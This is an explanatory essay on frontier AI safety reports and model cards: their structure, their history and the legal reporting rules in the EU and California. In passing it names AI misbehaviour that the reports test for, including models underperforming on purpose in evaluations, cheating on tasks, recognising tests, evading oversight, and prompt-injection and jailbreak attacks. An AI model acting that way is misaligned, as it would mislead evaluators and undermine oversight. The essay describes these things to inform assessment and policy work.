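# Safety reports on individual frontier AI models and how they build on model cards

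## What these reports are and which documents carry them

A per-model safety report explains how the developer of an advanced AI model tested it for severe risks, which safeguards it applied and why it judged release acceptable. Developers write these reports for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which some laws define by the computing power used in training. The reports descend from the model card, a short document on a trained model's uses and limits that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. They also give outsiders a place to look for evidence that a developer followed its own rules for handling dangerous models, which frontier developers usually publish.

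A document's contents are a better guide to its kind than its title, because developers use different names. Anthropic and OpenAI call their documents system cards, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have used "model card". Usage can also vary within one company. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a stray "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but another correction it logged four days later referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

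### One release: Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model that improves on its predecessor, Opus 5, in coding and long professional tasks. Three texts came out that day. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is for customers. It covers performance and price, with a short passage on safety and a link to the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is the safety report. METR (2026), an outside testing organisation, posted a summary of its tests on its own site, and the same summary appears in the card.

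The announcement and the card differ in content as well as length. The announcement highlights the model's record score on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. The card's executive summary also includes less flattering results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model acting through software tools) without the extra protections used in its products, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison.

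Anthropic builds its cards on a common plan. The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, shows the full plan, and the Opus 5.5 summary opens with the same headings in the same order. The Fable and Mythos card is more than 210 pages long. Its three-page introduction covers the training data in a single general paragraph. The next 31 pages cover "RSP evaluations", the tests that Anthropic's own safety rules require. They assess whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could speed up AI research itself. The evidence ranges from trials run by people to automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences.

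The next chapter spends 14 pages on cyberattacks. Its first half measures how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software, including the Firefox browser. The rest covers how much the safeguards block and how easily a determined user can get around them. Another 18 pages cover ordinary harms: replies to harmful requests, child safety, conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and political bias. The next 13 pages cover agents, with tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read.

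The alignment assessment is the longest chapter, at 49 pages, and covers how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Anthropic's staff looked at incidents from use inside the company, searched the training data for cheating, and tested the model for honesty. They also checked whether the assessment can be trusted, since a model might underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. The last two chapters cover the model's possible welfare (27 pages) and its general capabilities (40 pages of benchmarks in programming, mathematics, law and medicine). The chapter most directly tied to the company's safety rules fills about a seventh of the document, so page count is a poor measure of how much a card reveals about severe risk.

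### Frameworks, thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the RSP as voluntary. The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. That document covers California's SB 53, under which developers publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and the EU's Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the voluntary rules came first and that legislators in California, New York and the EU built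 on them.

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, paired each capability level with a set of required protections. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

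Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much judgement such a definition requires. A model has "CB-1" capability if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could in practice replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1 but not CB-2. Nobody can directly test what a malicious person could achieve with a model, so staff have to infer it from proxies, such as performance on a sequence-design task, and no test score settles the question on its own. The threshold for AI research looks more exact, since it requires AI to have produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development work. But staff still have to judge how much of any change in pace is due to AI.

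The thresholds also change. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Between two of its periodic risk assessments, it revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. To know what a developer means by saying that a model falls below a threshold, readers therefore need the version of the framework in force at the time.

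Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capability. They include training a model to refuse, filters that catch misuse, checks on who holds an account, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show the difference between capability and safeguard because they are one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos 5.1, which it offers to vetted people and organisations. A test of the model's underlying ability therefore has to use Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, while a test of what an ordinary user can obtain has to use Fable 5.1. In the card, Anthropic states which version it tested in each section.

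Residual risk is the danger that remains once the safeguards are working. A user may find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters (a jailbreak), or a vetted customer may turn out to be dishonest. Tighter filters reduce this risk but also block more harmless requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it worked on how often its filters block harmless requests. The decision to release a model is a judgement about residual risk, so a report with only capability scores cannot justify it.

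### From the framework to the published report

A developer produces a safety report on a model in four steps: it writes a framework, tests the model, decides internally whether the safeguards are sufficient, and publishes an account. The public can see some of these steps better than others.

The framework is the document the public can see most fully. Anthropic publishes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on its website, along with earlier versions and marked-up copies that show each change. Readers can trace how the "AI Safety Levels" that organised the first policy were reduced to some notes in an appendix.

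The public sees only the testing that the developer chooses to write up. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at several points in training and also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but also brought in external evaluators and considered their findings when judging risk and deciding to launch. The results in the card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted.

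The internal decision is the hardest part for outsiders to see. At OpenAI, under version 2 of its framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group may recommend deployment, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, the first under version 2, OpenAI wrote that the group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The card includes the evaluations, so readers can judge whether the scores support that conclusion, but they cannot tell from OpenAI's statement how close the models were to a different decision or whether anyone in the group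 disagreed.

External testing does not necessarily fill this gap. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that outside tests were consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR, which ran such tests, states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings are evidence about the model's ability, but the judgment that this evidence puts the model below the threshold is Anthropic's.

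### How developers divide the material

Anthropic publishes two kinds of safety document: a system card released with a model, and a periodic Risk Report. The Risk Report assesses catastrophic risk across the company's models, considering both their abilities and the protections around them. It comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic published the first one under version 3 of its policy in February 2026.

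Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 is 186 pages long and is structured quite differently from a model card. A card goes through tests one by one, while the report's section on misalignment makes one long argument in eight numbered claims. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern misalignment that Anthropic may have failed to detect, and the chance that its monitoring would stop the harm. A list of limitations follows, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also covers two other threat models, one for automated research and one for chemical and biological weapons. In the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader judges both to be less formalised than the misalignment case.

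A Risk Report can also cover models that the public will never use. The August edition includes Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release and that was apparently stronger than its best released model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A system used only inside the company would have no launch to prompt a system card. Risk Reports therefore widen coverage, although Anthropic's policy allows it to redact parts of the published text.

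The drawback is that neither document is complete on its own. The Opus 5.5 card relies on the August Risk Report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. That report came out more than five weeks before Opus 5.5, and its misalignment section centres on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic addresses such gaps with updates in its cards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has a two-page section on changes to the Risk Report's claims. Anyone who wants to check the conclusion for a new model has to read the older argument, then the update, and decide whether the argument still holds.

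OpenAI's public account is the system card, which summarizes two internal documents for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report contains the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold, and the Safeguards Report contains the case that the protections are sufficient. OpenAI's cards are much shorter than Anthropic's, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published two documents on Gemini 3 Pro. The model card gave the usual information on design, intended use and benchmark results, and a separate Frontier Safety Framework report on severe risks covered the framework's risk areas in turn. Together they were still short by Anthropic's standards. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Google's reporting with the 150 pages Anthropic published for a model released the same month.

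Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card that combined benchmarks with a short section on critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, is a few pages long and covers misuse, dangerous knowledge, and traits such as deceptiveness.

| Developer | Document | What it covers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card | One model, or two configurations of it: framework tests, safeguards, behaviour, welfare, general capabilities | Yes |
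| Anthropic | Risk Report | Catastrophic risk across models, including some unreleased ones | Yes, with redactions |
| OpenAI | System card | The models in one launch: safety tests, safeguards, the advisory group's finding | Yes |
| OpenAI | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Evidence on thresholds and on whether safeguards suffice | No |
| Google DeepMind | Model card (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) | Design, intended use, benchmarks | Yes |
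| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework report (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) | Severe risks, by the framework's risk areas | Yes |
| Meta | Model card (Llama 4, 2025) | Uses, training, benchmarks, short section on critical risks | Yes |
| xAI | Model card (Grok 4, 2025) | Misuse, behavioural traits, dangerous knowledge | Yes |

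## What they inherit from datasheets and model cards

In early 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset or a trained model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) started with the data, because a dataset's flaws spread to the models that people train and test on it. It cites a study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.

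Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. Motivation covers why the creators made it and who paid for it. Composition covers what it contains, what is missing and whether it identifies people or subpopulations. Collection process covers how the creators gathered the data, what they paid the workers and whether the people in the data consented. The other groups are preprocessing, cleaning and labelling; uses; distribution; and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also say that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

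*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the companion document for models. Developers were releasing models for health care, hiring and policing with little information about where the models failed, and systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

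The main demand is that developers break down the results in the quantitative analyses by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, since an average can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in its factories.

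One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. At the chosen setting, four error rates were between 4% and 14% overall, but they varied by age and gender. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their real smiles. Based on these figures, Mitchell and colleagues advised that the model may suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, but may not suit a diverse audience. They also noted that the test did not cover race or skin type.

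Developers still write cards like this for narrow models. In November 2026 OpenAI published one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which Mitchell co-wrote, describes the classifier's results by racial group. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Organisations that use the classifier can consider such figures when setting its sensitivity or deciding where to add human review.

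### FactSheets, system cards and transparency reports

Two months before the model card paper appeared, IBM researchers proposed a document with a wider scope in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that customers usually buy a service, such as speech translation, which may combine several models. Such a service can be unsafe even when each component is safe, or safe despite having unsafe components. A FactSheet therefore documents the whole service under five headings: purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. Safety includes fairness and how the service copes when real data differ from its training data. Security covers attacks, such as inputs altered to fool the service. Lineage is the history of the service's data, models and tests. A supplier can add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and every change to the service requires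 a new version.

Arnold and colleagues modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in industries such as telecommunications. In it, a company gives written assurance that its product meets a specified standard, and the company runs the tests itself.

The term "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) used it for an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta first tried the idea on the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. The experts it consulted had stressed that a model's effects depend on how the wider product uses the model's outputs. Meta later released 22 system cards to help people understand and customise what they see on Facebook and Instagram. It still maintains some of them, and updated *Instagram Feed AI system* in June 2026.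 Today's safety reports share the name and the attention to the system around the model, but Meta's cards explain products to ordinary users.

OpenAI gave the term "system card" its present meaning in March 2023, when it published one for GPT-4, a large language model. The card mainly covered the model's dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and what OpenAI had done to reduce them before launch. OpenAI also withheld much of what belongs in a model card. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on their openness, quotes GPT-4's technical report as giving "no further details" about the model's size, computing power, dataset construction or training method.

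*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report periodically on 100 fixed indicators, covering the data and labour behind a model, its evaluations and its use. The proposal is modelled on the transparency reports that social media companies have published regularly since Google first counted government requests for data and removals in 2010. Those companies chose what to include, which made their reports hard for outsiders to compare, so the paper sets the contents in advance. A developer that declines to disclose something should keep the field and, if possible, explain why, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 when it cited competition and safety. The follow-up, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), included rudimentary reports of this kind, which the developers had checked.

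Bommasani and colleagues saw their report as a tool for public accountability and risk management, whereas many earlier documents were for AI researchers who wanted better scientific practice. Governments had begun to ask for something similar. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would publish reports on their most powerful new models. The reports would cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, along with significant limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. The pledge matched only seven of the 100 indicators, none of which concerned data, labour or computing power. Current safety reports similarly cover tests in detail but include little on how the developer made the model.

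### A model card beside a current safety report

Anthropic's system cards are easy to compare with model cards because the company also publishes short summaries of them on its Transparency Hub website. The summaries use headings, such as "Acceptable Uses" and "Training Data", that closely resemble those of the original model card (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the nine sections of a model card with these summaries and the full system cards.

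| Model card section | Counterpart in a current safety report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Release date, inputs and outputs, general outline of training | Shrank: no model size or architecture |
| Intended use | Short description of the model's strengths, with a company-wide usage policy | Carried over, partly to another document |
| Factors | Test conditions, such as with or without extra safeguards | Conditions largely replaced groups of people |
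| Metrics | Refusal rates, attack success rates, capability scores | Carried over, with new measures |
| Evaluation data | Descriptions of the test sets and of how graders scored the answers | Carried over |
| Training data | A short general statement | Shrank |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by model, risk area and test condition | Grew overall, but results by demographic group shrank |
| Ethical considerations | Chapters on misuse, ordinary harms and the model's own behaviour | Grew from a short section into most of the document |
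| Caveats and recommendations | Limits of the model and of the tests | Carried over, with a new role |
| None | Threat models | New |
| None | Capability thresholds | New |
| A question about mitigations, under ethical considerations | Safeguards, with tests of how well they work | New as a subject for testing |
| None | The decision to release, with reasons | New |

Safety reports still describe intended use, but more loosely than model cards did. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Opus 5.5, as strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks, fixing bugs and producing polished documents, and refers readers to its Usage Policy for acceptable uses. The smile detector's card could list a few suitable uses and rule out emotion detection, but nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model.

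The practice of describing evaluation data has survived better. Anthropic states that its test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, that another Claude model graded the answers, and that the test is open source. Mitchell and colleagues wanted this kind of detail, along with evaluation datasets that outsiders could use. It is harder to decide how much to publish about tests for dangerous capabilities.

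Anthropic says much less about training data. The Opus 5.5 summary covers it in two sentences. One lists public information from online sources, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data from other models, and the other mentions cleaning and filtering. In the Sonnet 5.5 summary, Anthropic limits the user data to feedback, bug reports and data that users explicitly allowed it to train on. Readers cannot tell whether the two models were trained differently or only described differently. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data might be proprietary, but they still wanted basic details of how the data were distributed across groups. Neither summary gives these details or answers the datasheet's questions about pay and funding.

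Some information on training data now appears in a separate document. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a form for the EU market. Its "Model Card" entry refers readers to the company's system cards, another sign that developers use the two names loosely.

Results by demographic group are also less central than they were in model cards. The Sonnet 5.5 summary has none by race, sex or age. The nearest equivalent is the political test, which compares the model's answers to matching requests from opposite sides. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness through Anthropic's developer interface, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Demographic results have probably become less central partly for technical reasons. A smile detector produces one result per face, so a tester can count its errors by group, whereas a chatbot writes long answers, often with no information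 about who is asking. But the OpenAI classifier's results show that gaps between groups can still be large.

The term "threshold" has changed its meaning. In a model card, a "decision threshold" is the score at which a classifier switches from one answer to another, which was 0.5 for the smile detector. A user may want to adjust this setting, whereas a capability threshold in a safety framework limits what the developer may do.

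The new parts of a safety report grew mostly out of the model card's ethics section. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers use this section to identify who might be harmed, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what they had done to reduce it. In the smile detector's card, the section is two sentences about celebrity photographs. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes recasting it in terms of trustworthiness and risk management. Frontier developers have gone further by organising tests, thresholds and safeguards around threat models, which describe who or what could cause a particular harm and how.

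### Describing a model and defending a claim about risk

Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The card did not have to contain that review. A reader of the smile detector's card wanted to know whether the model would work for a particular purpose, and was free to use it or not.

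A safety report has to include at least the main reasoning of such a review, because some of its readers will never use the model but would bear the consequences if the developer were wrong. They need grounds for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the difference by opening with a short description of the model, followed immediately by an argument about risk. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that it had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend), and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying traits of that kind. A mistake in any of these steps would weaken the conclusion.

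A developer that cannot determine the likelihood or size of a harm may say so in a model card's ethics section, noting that it considered the harm. The card is still useful, since a cautious buyer can choose another model. In a safety report, the same admission leaves the case for release incomplete, so the developer has to add more tests, stronger safeguards or an explanation of why the uncertainty is tolerable.

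A weakness that would be a warning to users in a model card can be evidence in the developer's favour in a safety report. For example, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did poorly on long research projects without a fixed path, and treats this as a limit on its ability to replace experts in weapons development. Because a low score is reassuring, readers have to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. Developers have the opposite incentive in a model card, where they want their product to look capable.

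Anthropic concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, did not reach CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, largely because stronger Claude models had not reached it either. But on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model card would only need to report this result, but in a safety report it counts against the premise that the smaller model is weaker, so Anthropic had to address it. The company replied that Haiku 5.5 struggled with long research tasks and with using its predictions to design new sequences. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the judgment that design and long research matter more than prediction, which cannot be established from the scores alone.

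Of the earlier documents, the FactSheet comes closest to this kind of reasoning, since a declaration of conformity is a claim that a product meets a standard. But Arnold and colleagues wanted standard tests, precise enough for customers to repeat, because suppliers who chose their own metrics and test conditions might pick flattering ones. A frontier developer typically writes its own safety framework, runs most of the tests and then declares that the model passes. Mitchell and colleagues had conceded that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's honesty, and recommended other checks, such as third-party audits. Dishonesty or wishful thinking in a model card can mislead the people who choose the model, and in a safety report it can also put people at risk who had no say in that choice.

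### One document or several

Users and the public need different things, so developers have to decide whether to serve both with one document. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue for combining the material. They write for organisations that adopt AI systems, and they compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. They would make the model card a section of the system card, or a document linked from it, so that adopters can consider the model's limits and the system's protections together.

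The same evidence often serves both buyers choosing a model and people assessing its risks. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for work that includes browser use. In tests of prompt injection, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but 24.4% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. A business that plans to use the model this way needs the second figure, and so does anyone assessing the residual risk. If the figure appeared only in a long safety document, many buyers would miss it.

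Extra documents also take time to prepare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) warns that new forms and checklists duplicate work that already goes into model cards and system cards, and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. The paper's tool fills in much of its record automatically from existing sources.

The case for separate documents starts with the design of the model card, because a developer can follow the template faithfully and report almost nothing about severe risk. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and examined the existing templates. It found that the original model card has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. The card also lacks rules for linking each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt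 and a metric.

Dhar and colleagues' remedy, the EvalCard, summarizes a model's evaluations, with separate fields for safety results and third-party risk assessments. In their example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, both fields read "N.A", so readers can easily see what is missing. This is an improvement, but the EvalCard has no place for thresholds, safeguards or decisions. It was designed to report results better, and results alone are not enough to argue that a risk is acceptable.

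Developers also separate model cards from safety reports to some extent. OpenAI used the classic model card form for its child-safety classifier, where the key question is how well the model works and for whom. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, starts with the danger that more realistic pictures could make deepfakes more convincing, then describes the layers of protection. Google DeepMind divides its two documents on Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way.

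A sensible arrangement is to keep one body of evidence and draw separate documents from it for different readers. Anthropic comes close to this with its Transparency Hub, where a customer can read a few pages on a model and follow a link to the full system card. The weakness is that the documents can become inconsistent. The Opus 5.5 summary describes the model's protections as "ASL-3", a label from Anthropic's older AI Safety Levels. The Sonnet 5.5 summary on the same page instead refers to the chemical and biological misuse protections Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5. A reader has to go on to the section on weapons tests to learn that Opus 5.5 has broader protections than Sonnet 5.5.

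## What the law says a report must contain

Developers decide how to divide safety material among their documents, but they are no longer entirely free to choose what to include. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which supports its AI Act, developers give a regulator a long and largely confidential report. Under California's SB 53, they publish a shorter one. New York has copied most of California's rules and will apply them from January 2027.

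The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly the large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Code sets out one way of doing so. Providers may choose another, but most of the relevant ones have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to report on each model. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, according to the chapter.

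### The EU's Model Report

Commitment 7 has seven measures. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set the contents of the Model Report, 7.6 covers updates, and 7.7 covers delivery to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models.

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the company's other models. Public system cards contain little on these subjects, so this part of the old model card now appears mainly in a document for the regulator. The Code requires only a high-level description, but the AI Office can request a detailed account of the architecture under Measure 10.1. The signatory also reports how people use the model and are likely to use it, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. The signatory also lists each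 version on the market, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and describes how their safeguards and risks differ.

The same measure requires a model specification, which explains how the developer intends the model to behave. It includes the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a user's first message). The AI Office can then check whether odd behaviour in a test follows from the developer's intentions.

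Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to justify going ahead by explaining in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable under criteria the signatory wrote itself. Its safety framework normally defines tiers for each risk, which are based on measurable capabilities and work like capability thresholds. The framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory applies the tiers with a safety margin, which must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its full ability, or that users get around the safeguards.

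Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% on a test of laboratory planning, and its model scores 40%. If better prompts or tools could add 15 points, the model could reach the tier despite the ten-point margin. The Code requires a margin appropriate to the risk but does not specify its size, so the developer has to justify its choice in the report.

The signatory also lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which makes the argument easier to check later. Anthropic, for example, argued that Claude Haiku 5.5 fell below CB-2 because stronger Claude models had. That argument would no longer hold if one of the stronger models were found to have reached CB-2. Finally, the signatory describes how it made the decision and whether external evaluators or other outsiders, such as governments, influenced it.

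Measure 7.3, the longest of the seven, covers the evidence. The signatory explains how it identified each risk and estimated its probability and severity, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It compares the level of risk when safeguards are in place with the level when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It provides all the test results that help in understanding the risks. For each test, it describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It also compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where that applies, and states what access and resources the testers had.

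The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Readers can often spot a broken test from a transcript when the score doesn't reveal it, such as a test the model failed because a software tool did not work. Random selection stops a developer from picking its best examples. However, if a model cheats in 5% of its runs, five random transcripts have only about a 23% chance of including a case (1 − 0.95⁵), and the AI Office would need 59 transcripts for a 95% chance. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office request a larger sample and requiring the developer to add any particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

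Measure 7.3 also covers safeguards and their limitations. For example, the Code mentions that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot. For security, the signatory states which attackers it means to keep out and how its protections do so. It also outlines in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to introduce.

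Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include or link to any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over the publication of their findings. A signatory that used an external evaluator for its model tests must explain its choice of evaluator. If it used none, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one.

Under Measure 7.5, the signatory informs the AI Office of anything about the model that materially changes the picture of risk across the wider field. Examples include a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to distribute training, and written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. Harder-to-follow reasoning would take away some of the protection of a developer that relies on reading it to catch misbehaviour.

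Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Such grounds include a serious incident, a change in the model's tools, or one of the conditions the signatory listed under Measure 7.2. If the signatory deliberately makes a change to the model that calls for an update, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless, for instance, their capabilities and behaviour have not changed or the signatory will release a stronger model in less than a month. Each update includes a changelog.

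Measure 7.7 requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact only what national security laws require it to. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider field. For about three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may therefore have the signatory's reasons without most of the test results that support them.

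### What the European public receives

The public receives much less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, and leaves out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. Signatories do not have to publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the Code's criteria.

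Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. There is a good argument that publication is almost always necessary for a frontier model, because outside researchers may find errors that the developer and the AI Office missed. A developer could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and is responsible for checking it. The measure also does not require developers to mark what they have removed, so a reader of a public system card cannot tell from the card alone how much more the AI Office knows.

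### California's transparency report

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 22757.12(c) requires them to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A product page could cover all seven, and none requires the developer to report on testing.

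Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with their affiliates' exceeds $500 million, must add four summaries. These cover:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps that the developer took to follow the framework for this model.

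SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The passages on child safety, eating disorders and political bias in Anthropic's cards therefore go beyond what the law requires.

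A developer can comply by publishing the required information as part of a larger document, and the law specifically mentions system cards and model cards. This avoids duplication, but readers may have to search a 200-page card for the few passages that fulfil the legal duty.

A Model Report must contain much more detail than SB 53 requires. For Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 weapons threshold, SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its result. In a Model Report, Anthropic would also have to explain the safety margin, describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, include random samples from each relevant test, and state what would overturn the conclusion.

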